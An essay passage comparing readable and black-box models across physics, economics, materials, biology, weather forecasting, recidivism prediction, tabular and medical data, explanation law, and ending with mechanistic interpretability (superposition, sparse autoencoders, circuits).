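Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Neighbouring bins start out with unrelated random representations, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained network's bins, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. In a simpler task with *V* bins and *D* training items, they found that

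$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}},$$

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The bins are also too coarse to show much of the force's effect. Each is 0.0143 Earth–sun distances wide. In a week, the sun's gravity pulls Earth about 0.0145 Earth–sun distances, or roughly one bin, away from where its previous motion would have taken it. It pulls Neptune about a thousandth of a bin. Half of the sequences used weekly steps, and in those the network could hardly have measured the force from a few recent positions, although it could still continue a curve through many earlier ones.

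Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network continuous coordinates. Small errors then built up, because the network's predictions become its own inputs, and its planets crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted better than the best binned network at every training set size.

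Even so, it had not learned Newton's law. The last change was to cut the context from 100 past positions to two. If the star's mass is fixed, two positions are enough to calculate the next one:

$$x_{i+1}\approx 2x_i-x_{i-1}+a(x_i)\,\Delta t^2$$

Here *a* is the acceleration due to gravity, or force per unit of mass, and Δ*t* is the time step. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1. The time step is 0.2, and the planet's last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity changes the first coordinate by −0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A network that receives only the two positions has to supply that −0.04, so it must compute something equivalent to the force.

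To check, Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal activations reproduces a known quantity. The table gives approximate R² values.

| Past positions in context | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long context seems to have found Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it, and it predicted better. If each position is off by 0.01, a speed calculated from two positions is off by about 0.07, or 7% of the planet's speed in the example, while an ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of the error. Restricting the context produced the force law but made the forecasts worse, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the long-context network.

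A linear probe shows that a network contains information, but not whether the network uses it. This limitation matters less for the two-position network, which could hardly predict without using the force.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force would do better in radically new conditions, but they didn't test this. It is plausible for some changes, such as a collision that knocks a planet onto a new orbit. After two steps, the two-position network would be using only post-collision positions, while the other network would still be fitting one ellipse to parts of two orbits. But the two-position network would fail if the star were heavier, because it was trained on stars of a single mass and two positions aren't enough to infer a different one. The stars simulated by Vafa and colleagues ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so a context of two positions would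 have been too short there.

### New lotteries

Researchers in other fields have tested whether restricted models do better when conditions change. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since LSTMs predicted flow better than CaRT+ on ungauged rivers in Australia.

Economics provides one of the clearest successes for restricted models. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, predicted how people value lotteries with two possible prizes. The quantity to predict was the certainty equivalent, the sure payment that a person considers as good as the lottery. One of their economic models, cumulative prospect theory, has four parameters. Two of them bend the probability *p* of a prize into a decision weight:

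$$w(p)=\frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

With δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, and with money valued in proportion to its amount, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $44 and a 5% chance is worth $12. So the formula can describe people who overvalue unlikely wins and undervalue even chances.

The black boxes were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from the most similar training examples. The data covered 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. When trained and tested on the same group, both black boxes beat the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's.

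Andrews and colleagues then trained the models on one group and used them to predict another. In an earlier version of their paper, they divided each model's error by the lowest error any of the models could reach when fitted directly to the new group. From the 5th to the 95th percentile, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two did equally well in the easiest transfers, but the random forest's bad cases were far worse.

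The black boxes' weaker transfer seems to come from changes in the lotteries rather than from overfitting to one group's habits. The black boxes transferred about as well as the economic models when both groups had faced the same lotteries, but the gap was wider than in the main test when the lotteries didn't overlap at all. Prospect theory's structure lets it value a lottery unlike any in its training data. With the parameters above, a 5% chance of $1,000 is worth $120. A random forest averages training outcomes, so if nobody in the training group valued a lottery above $100, it can't predict more than $100. The predictions of the study's form of kernel regression fall toward zero far from its training examples.

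The team used two basic black-box algorithms at their default settings, although tuning them within a group made transfer worse. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap, as one would expect if more varied data leave less to extrapolate. The datasets were also small, and a network pretrained on millions of choices, as Centaur was, might behave differently.

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, lists several laboratory settings where economic models predict nearly as well as flexible algorithms. Switching to a black-box algorithm in these settings adds little accuracy and may sacrifice the ability to make predictions for new lotteries.

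### New materials

Muckley, Saal and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*, tested very simple models on nine datasets, six of them about materials. Each simple model was a straight line through a single engineered feature. To find the feature, a program generated 500,000 random products of the original inputs raised to various powers, and kept the one that correlated best with the outcome. For the strength of concrete, one result was

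$$\frac{\text{cement}^{1/2}\times\text{age}^{1/4}}{\text{fine aggregate}^{1/2}\times\text{water}^{3/2}}.$$

Doubling the concrete's age raises this feature by 19%, and doubling the water cuts it by 65%.

The team compared these lines with random forests and neural networks on interpolation and extrapolation. For interpolation, they held out random rows. For extrapolation, they sorted the rows into clusters of similar cases and held out whole clusters. They divided each model's error by the standard deviation of the test outcomes, so a score of 1 is no better than predicting the test-set average for every row.

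| Test | Median error, one-feature line | Median error, black boxes | Share of tests the line won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 13% |
| Extrapolation | 0.81 | 0.77 | about 40% |

Muckley and colleagues conclude that people often overstate the trade-off between interpretability and performance, especially for extrapolation. But the gap closed mainly because the black-box models became much less accurate. An error of 0.81 corresponds to an R² of about 0.34, and 0.77 to about 0.41, so neither kind of model predicted unfamiliar clusters well.

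The study's design also favoured the linear models. The program chose each feature by its correlation with outcomes in a separate validation cluster, while the black boxes never trained on those outcomes and ran at default settings. Adding the engineered feature to the black boxes' inputs improved their extrapolation or left it unchanged in most cases, so a scientist who finds such a feature doesn't have to use it in a linear model.

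Some of the features are hard to call interpretable. The feature for the electronic band gap of certain crystals multiplies and divides five summary statistics of the elements' properties, one of them raised to the fourth power, then cubes the result. The formula is short but has no obvious physical meaning, and Rowan and Doostan would not count it as interpretable unless someone could derive it.

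### New gene perturbations

Biologists want to predict how switching genes on or off affects a cell, because there are far too many combinations to try. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared deliberately simple formulas with seven neural networks, five of them large models pretrained on single-cell data.

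For pairs of genes, the simple formula adds the separate effects. If activating gene A raises a third gene's activity by 2 units on a logarithmic scale and activating gene B raises it by 1, the formula predicts a rise of 3 for activating both. It can't represent any interaction between A and B, but it predicted unseen pairs better than all the networks. For single genes that weren't perturbed in the training data, none of the networks consistently beat a linear model, or even predicting the average effect for every perturbation.

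Having the right data helped more than having a flexible model. The best predictions for unseen genes came from a linear model that described each gene using data from perturbation experiments in another cell type. The large models were pretrained mostly on unperturbed cells. Most perturbations change most genes very little, so cautious predictions score well on average error, and a model gains little by finding a few large effects.

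### Record-breaking weather

In weather forecasting, where far more data is available, the evidence has shifted toward black-box models during 2026. Traditional forecasting models start from current measurements and solve the equations of atmospheric motion. Their form comes mostly from physical theory, although nobody could follow their calculations by hand. Neural models instead learn from decades of reconstructed past weather.

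*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES, a leading physics-based model, with the neural networks GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. A record was any value at a grid point more extreme than all values there in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records. The networks mostly beat HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES had smaller errors on heat, cold and wind records at almost every forecast range. The networks' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, which Zhang and colleagues took as strong evidence that the networks can't extrapolate.

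Another explanation is that the networks train to minimise average error, usually squared error, which rewards cautious forecasts. Suppose temperatures and a physics model's forecasts both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The forecast with the lowest squared error is then 0.8 times the physics forecast. The two forecasts contain the same information, since dividing the new one by 0.8 gives back the original.

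| Mean squared error | Physics forecast | Same forecast times 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Days when the temperature is 3 standard deviations above average | 0.72 | 1.40 |

The cautious forecast is more accurate overall but much less accurate on extreme days. Its average shortfall on those days also grows linearly with temperature. The pattern Zhang and colleagues found could therefore appear without any failure to extrapolate.

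Scoring only the days when a record occurred has another drawback, known as the forecaster's dilemma. It never penalises false alarms, so a model can do well by forecasting records too often. In October, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examined this in data from 2022. The second author is also the lead author of the April paper. For every 100 heat records that actually occurred, the models did as follows:

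| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

Which model is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. HRES beats Aurora if missing a record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which could easily be true of heatwave warnings. But a forecaster could also issue warnings when Aurora's forecast is slightly below the record. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models carried roughly the same information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and that most of the difference in scores came from how readily they forecast extremes.

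The comparison of single forecasts is still not fully settled. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the dilemma and found that HRES also did better when they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. HRES also gave fewer false alarms than GraphCast for the same share of records caught. By contrast, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that, after recalibrating every model's forecasts, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and forecast range it considered.

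Forecasts that give probabilities avoid much of the problem, because a model can predict a mild day and still give a record a 20% chance. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, tested two neural models of this kind, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. They compared them with the European centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show the range of likely weather. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records, depending on how far ahead the forecasts looked, were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble. For WeatherNext2, the share was 9% to 17%.

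The team also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For records three days ahead, WeatherNext2 improved on the physics ensemble's score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. A standard statistical correction that adjusts the centre and width of the physics ensemble cut its missed records to 9–16%, about the same as the neural models. So much of the problem was that the ensemble was too narrow, which a simple formula could fix. But the corrected ensemble forecast records too often, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the original's.

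This is the strongest case here of black boxes doing better in unusual conditions, although Wessel and colleagues tested only one year and only heat. A local record is also a fairly mild change in conditions. A temperature that breaks the April record in one place may be normal there in June, or normal in April a few hundred kilometres to the south, and a network trained on the whole globe has many such days in its training data. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions. In contrast, the random forest used to value an unfamiliar lottery had no comparable examples in its training data.

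## Are readable models good enough for decisions about people?

Readable models should have a good chance of matching complex ones in decisions about bail, loans and medical care. A court predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again may have only a few thousand past cases, with a few facts about each, whereas a neural weather model can learn from decades of measurements across the globe. Rearrest is also partly random, and noise of this kind helps simple models come close to complex ones in accuracy.

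### Three rules against 137 variables

COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use, is based on a questionnaire with 137 variables, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tried to match it with a model that would fit on an index card. Their data came from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a news organisation's study of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list for predicting a new arrest within two years:

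1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list predicts arrest for a 22-year-old with two prior offences but not for a 24-year-old with the same record. Over ten rounds of testing on held-out defendants, the list was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, counting COMPAS's medium and high scores as predictions of arrest. Results varied by nearly two percentage points from round to round, so the two were about equally accurate. A list that left out the defendant's sex did about as well.

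CORELS searches for the rule list with the lowest total of training error plus a penalty for each rule, here 0.005. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.345, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34% of the people in the data. Any list that starts with those two rules will have a total of at least 0.35, so CORELS discards all such lists. Because it discards only lists that can't have the lowest total, it ends with a proof that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data.

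The tie with COMPAS is weak evidence about complicated models, since experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is a black box only because it is secret. A second comparison in the paper is more relevant because it included random forests and several other standard algorithms, trained on the same records. None was significantly more accurate than the rule list.

COMPAS's accuracy of about 66% is only two points better than calling every defendant low-risk, once an error in ProPublica's data is corrected. In the original file, 45.1% of defendants reoffended within two years, so calling everyone low-risk would have been right for 55%. But Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people it couldn't follow for two years unless they had already reoffended, which left 998 too many reoffenders. Without them, the rate falls to 36.2%, and calling everyone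 low-risk is right for 64%. COMPAS's accuracy barely changes, at about 66% when its original error rates are applied to the corrected mix.

Untrained people predict recidivism almost as accurately as COMPAS. For *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid showed 400 online participants short descriptions of defendants from the same data. The participants were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

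### Twelve kinds of reoffending

Accuracy depends on the cutoff between high and low risk, so most researchers prefer a measure called AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, or 50 points out of 100.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compares models by AUC on six types of crime over two time spans. The table shows the gap in points between the best readable model and the best other model, regardless of which was ahead.

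| Data | Within two years | Within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County, 1,956 records | 0.3 to 1.7 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| Kentucky, about 250,000 records | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.5 |

In Kentucky, XGBoost, a black box that adds up many decision trees, was the best of the standard methods on every task, though its lead was small. In Broward, no method was consistently best, and simple linear formulas sometimes did best. This is consistent with flexible models needing more data to pull ahead.

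The readable models that came closest weren't index cards, though. One was the explainable boosting machine, an additive model (one curve per input) that also includes a few pairs of inputs. Another used 28 thresholds on 14 inputs. The shortest model for Kentucky gives one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three, and a third for at least five. It converts the total into a probability of reoffending within two years:

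$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2-\text{points}}}$$

A score of zero points means a predicted probability of 12%, one point means 27%, two means 50% and three means 73%. A judge could memorise this, but models of this type did worse in Kentucky than the other readable models. Much of the trade-off between accuracy and readability is therefore among readable models.

### Loans, prices and other tables

Rudin co-wrote the CORELS paper and the Kentucky study, and she has argued for readable models for years, so results from other groups matter. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues compared five additive models with six standard models on 12 datasets in *GAM(e) changer or not?* (2022) and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. On the classification tasks, the best black box led the best additive model by at most 0.012 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases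 against false alarms.

The largest gap the researchers found on a numerical prediction was for bike rentals, where the additive model's typical error was 0.060, compared with 0.041. The difference is only 0.019, but it makes the additive model's error 46% larger. One of the "additive" models that did well also produced plots that the researchers found hard to interpret when there were many inputs.

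INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports a comparison of readable and black-box models on nearly 100 classification datasets. Using a readable model meant no loss of accuracy on almost 70% of them. That is a good reason to try one first, but about three datasets in ten lost accuracy. It's also hard to tell in advance which readable method to try. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. The methods that search for the sparsest models also took much longer to train.

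The black boxes have improved since most of these comparisons. Pretrained transformers now lead TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables that ranks 99 methods. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them works. The model learns in advance from huge numbers of synthetic tables. Given a new table, it takes the labelled rows as context, much as a language model takes a prompt, and predicts the remaining rows without further training. To follow one loan decision, a person would have to trace how the transformer weighed thousands of earlier applicants.

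TabArena's ratings measure how often a model wins, not by how much. They work like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives its own model a rating of 1,866 and its predecessor 1,631, which implies that the newer model beats the older one about 79% of the time. Yet the best method on each dataset had an average error 7% lower than the newer model's and 11% lower than the older one's, so a high rating can come from many narrow wins. Still, any claim that readable models match black boxes on tables now needs testing against these transformers, because the older studies tested mostly against tree ensembles and small neural networks.

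### Patient records as sequences

A patient's record is a sequence of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. A logistic regression usually receives it as a list of counts, so the order and timing are lost unless someone adds them by hand. A transformer can process the events in order.

Early results suggested that this made little difference. In *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (2018), Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from records of 216,221 stays. Their neural networks reached an AUC of 0.95 at one hospital, and a logistic regression with much the same information reached 0.93. (The networks were older designs, not today's transformers.)

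The transformer clearly outperformed a simple model in a study of pancreatic cancer by Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), who trained on the diagnoses of about six million Danes. Its AUC for cancer within three years was about 0.88, against about 0.81 for the simple model, which ignored the order of the diagnoses. Timing probably matters a lot for this disease. Diabetes that began last year can be an early sign of pancreatic cancer, while diabetes that began twenty years ago is much weaker evidence. A doctor who knew this could add "diabetes diagnosed within the past year" to the regression, which would recover some of the lost accuracy and keep the model readable.

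Later models have been trained on far more data and many outcomes at once. Epic, a US maker of patient-record software, trained transformers on the records of 118 million patients. Its paper *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) reports that on 78 tasks these models generally matched or beat models trained for each task. Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained on data from 400,000 people in Britain, predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models for single diseases. Its advantage over those models is mainly breadth, which is less useful to a hospital that needs only one risk score than to a health service planning for hundreds of diseases.

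### How reading a model can make it more accurate

All these comparisons hold the data fixed, but in practice people often change the data after noticing something odd in a model.

Rudin's main example is the New York power-grid project. The data included barely comprehensible repair tickets and cable records from the nineteenth century. In Scallan's interview, Rudin recalls that she began with a black box, which was "a disaster" and recommended repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models and showed them to the power company's engineers, who helped her find faults in both the models and the data. She says accuracy then rose well above that of the black boxes.

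Suppose clerks entered 1900 whenever they didn't know a cable's age, and many of these cables were new. A model might then learn that the oldest cables rarely fail. An engineer who saw that rule would know at once that it was wrong and could trace it to the dates. A black box could learn the same false pattern, and as with the asthma patients, good accuracy on held-out records wouldn't reveal it. Correcting the dates would improve the data for both kinds of model.

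The case is Rudin's own account of one project, and it doesn't show that the final model had to be readable. Someone could use a simple model to clean the data, then train a black box on the cleaned data. But Rudin reports that the most accurate models the team found were sparse ones, built from features the team had refined during the project.

Short models are also less exposed to errors in use. Someone has to enter the answers to the COMPAS questionnaire, and Rudin asks what happens if 1% of entries are wrong. With 130 entries and independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake is

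$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73,$$

so about 73% of forms would contain an error. With the three inputs of the CORELS list, it would be about 3%.

However, the 73% applies to the whole form. According to the documentation that Rudin, Wang and Coker examined, the general reoffending score uses 26 of the questions and two ages. At the same 1% error rate, about 25% of those scores would include at least one wrong entry, and many of the errors would be too small to change a decision. The 1% is also an assumption. Even so, a defendant can check three facts in a minute. Short forms don't prevent every mistake, though. Angelino and colleagues note that officials have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a published score with only nine factors, in serious criminal cases.

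### Does it help the person who decides?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested the common assumption that a judge or doctor who can see how a model works will rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Across a series of experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see its formula and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two features or eight. The predictions were the same in every condition.

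People who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. They were also less likely to correct the model when its prediction was far off for an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from the apartment's odd details.

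These were online participants paid small amounts to estimate prices. A doctor has more knowledge to check the formula against and more reason to do so. But the result shifts the burden of proof to those who make the assumption, which failed in a simple case where the formula was short and everyone understood the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to how well the person and the AI did together.

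A study of insurance claims is more encouraging. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, built a model that reads a description of a car accident and decides whether the insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable. An expert chose eight concepts that the model had to base its decision on, such as whether the other driver took defensive action, and fixed whether each one counted for or against liability. Accuracy fell from 68.7% to 60.8%. On a second dataset of beer reviews it fell from 84.2% to 77.4%, and the average loss was 7.34 percentage points.

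A less restrictive version of the insurance model reached 66.3% accuracy, but its top-ranked concept for a labelled sentence was correct only 20% of the time, compared with 46% for the stricter version. So most of the lost accuracy could be recovered only by making the concepts less reliable. The restrictions reduced accuracy much more here than they did on tables of criminal records, probably because eight concepts leave out a lot of what a written statement says.

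Despite the loss of accuracy, people helped by the stricter model worked faster than people with no AI, and their confidence better matched how often they were right. A less accurate model can therefore still be useful, but readability may not be why it helped, since a black box's predictions might have helped as much or more.

### Auditors and developers are users too

Defenders of readable models can reply that these experiments test the wrong people. The engineers in New York had time, knew the subject and could change the model, rather than having to decide about one cable in a few seconds. An auditor who examines thousands of decisions is in a similar position, and the dispute over COMPAS shows how hard auditing is when the model is secret.

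ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the score using other measures, such as the share of defendants rated medium or high risk who did reoffend, which was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

Both sets of figures are correct. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *h* the share of reoffenders that the score flags and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags is then

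$$h\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}.$$

In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. Suppose a score flagged 63% of reoffenders in each group, and 61% of the people it flagged in each group reoffended. It would still wrongly flag 43% of Black non-reoffenders and 26% of white ones. When the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, no score can equalise all three measures across the groups unless it makes no mistakes.

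The CORELS list has a similar imbalance even though it doesn't use race. Its three rules visibly rely on age and criminal record, and Black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes against 2.6. This doesn't make the list fair, since policing affects who gets a record, but people can at least argue about the rules themselves, such as whether an 18-year-old man with no prior offences should count as high-risk.

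ProPublica also claimed that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score after adjusting for age, prior offences and other factors. To check this, Rudin, Wang and Coker had to reconstruct part of COMPAS from the outside. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history. These scores fell by 0.056 per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that, although the documentation implies a straight line. After subtracting this curve, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history.

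"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" criticizes ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS for assuming that age has a linear effect. ProPublica's published regression actually sorted people into three age bands, which has a similar weakness because it treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. Neither side can prove its case without the COMPAS formula. If Northpointe had published it, anyone could have checked how it uses age and whether it uses race at all.

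### What the law requires

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems.

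Laws that require explanations require reasons, which a lender can try to get from a post-hoc explanation of a black-box model. INSEAD Knowledge therefore goes too far in concluding that readable models are the only option under such laws. Writing before the AI Act, Rudin raised almost the opposite concern, that it was unclear whether an explanation under EU law had to be accurate or complete.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a contract to an Austrian customer after an automated credit check. The court held that such a customer is entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. A post-hoc explanation that misdescribes the model would be hard to defend under this standard. But a readable model doesn't automatically meet it either,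 since someone still has to explain the formula in words the customer can follow.

Rudin proposes a stricter rule for certain high-stakes decisions that would ban black boxes when a readable model performs equally well. She accepts that applying this rule too broadly could discourage companies from building useful models, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they then make public. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem.

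The stricter rule would need a definition of "equally well". The tie in Broward County would qualify, but a regulator would have to decide whether to give up XGBoost's small lead in Kentucky for a readable model. The reporting rule avoids this decision, but a company that wants to sell a black box has little reason to build a good readable model for comparison. Publishing the data, or letting an independent team build the readable model, would make the comparison harder to rig.

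## What does it take to understand a large transformer after training?

Laws that require reasons for automated decisions depend on somebody being able to give accurate ones. Rudin argues that nobody can do this for a black box. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model, so the model would have been interpretable all along. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

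### Imitating a model and opening it

Rudin is criticising a particular kind of explanation, a second model that researchers train to reproduce the black box's outputs. Such a surrogate can mislead even where its outputs are right. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. A surrogate that uses race could match most of the predictions, although the black box never uses race. (Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS.)

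In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look inside the trained network and try to work out what its parts do, rather than relying only on a model that imitates it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes the aim as uncovering the causal mechanisms. Researchers can then test an account by intervening on the network. In the rearrest example, they could find the internal value that seems to carry the number of prior offences, change it from three to zero, and see whether the predicted risk falls as their account implies. If the surrogate were right that only race mattered, the predicted risk would stay the same.

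Rudin's argument applies less directly here, because an account of a mechanism can be incomplete without being wrong. "This neuron raises the probability of the word *John*" can be true even if a thousand other neurons also affect that word. But her argument still applies to any claim to explain the whole network, since an exact account of everything the network does could be much shorter than the network itself only if the network were needlessly large. The main questions about these methods are how much they leave out and how much work they take.

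### Why one neuron can serve several concepts

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. Part of each layer is attention. The rest is a feed-forward block made of neurons, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field. In the basic design, neuron *j* computes an activation *s* and adds a multiple of a fixed list *v* to the token's representation *x*:

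$$s_j=\sigma(k_j\cdot x),\qquad x\leftarrow x+\sum_j s_j v_j$$

The weights *k* determine which pattern the neuron detects, and *v* determines what the neuron contributes when it detects that pattern. The function σ typically turns negative values into zero or close to zero.

Such a network would be easier to read if each neuron detected one concept. But in a well-known image network, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts in this way:

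$$A=(1,\;0),\qquad B=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad C=(-0.5,\;-0.87)$$

If only A is present, the two neurons read 1 and 0. The test for a concept multiplies each of its two numbers by the matching neuron's reading and adds the results. This gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and setting negative values to zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the readings add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the test gives 0.5 for both A and B instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only when the concepts seldom occur together. It also makes the first neuron hard to interpret on its own, because all three concepts change its reading.

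### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The autoencoder converts a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *a*, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

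$$a=\max(0,\;Wx+c),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_j a_j f_j$$

Each *f* is a direction called a feature, and *a* measures how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts *W*, *c*, *b* and the features to minimise

$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j a_j$$

averaged over many activations, with every *f* fixed at length 1. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, and the second keeps most features inactive. In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would have A, B and C as its features. People or language models then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a name.

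The penalty that makes the features readable also makes them inaccurate. If only A is present, at strength 1, and λ is 0.2, the loss is (1 − *a*)² + 0.2*a*. This is lowest at *a* = 0.9, so the autoencoder understates the concept by 10%. Newer designs limit the number of active features directly, which avoids this error, but they still don't rebuild the activations exactly.

The penalty can also produce features that don't correspond to the network's concepts. When A and B occur together, describing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single feature along (0.5, 0.87) describes the pair equally well with a penalty of λ. If the pair is common enough, the autoencoder may learn it as one feature, even if later layers of the network use A and B separately.

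Some researchers have become less optimistic about sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving the method lower priority. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott discuss this in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), noting that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

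### Linking features into a circuit

A list of features doesn't show how the network gets from a prompt to an answer. To find out, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of connected units that performs one task. In a standard example, GPT-2 has to continue "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32.

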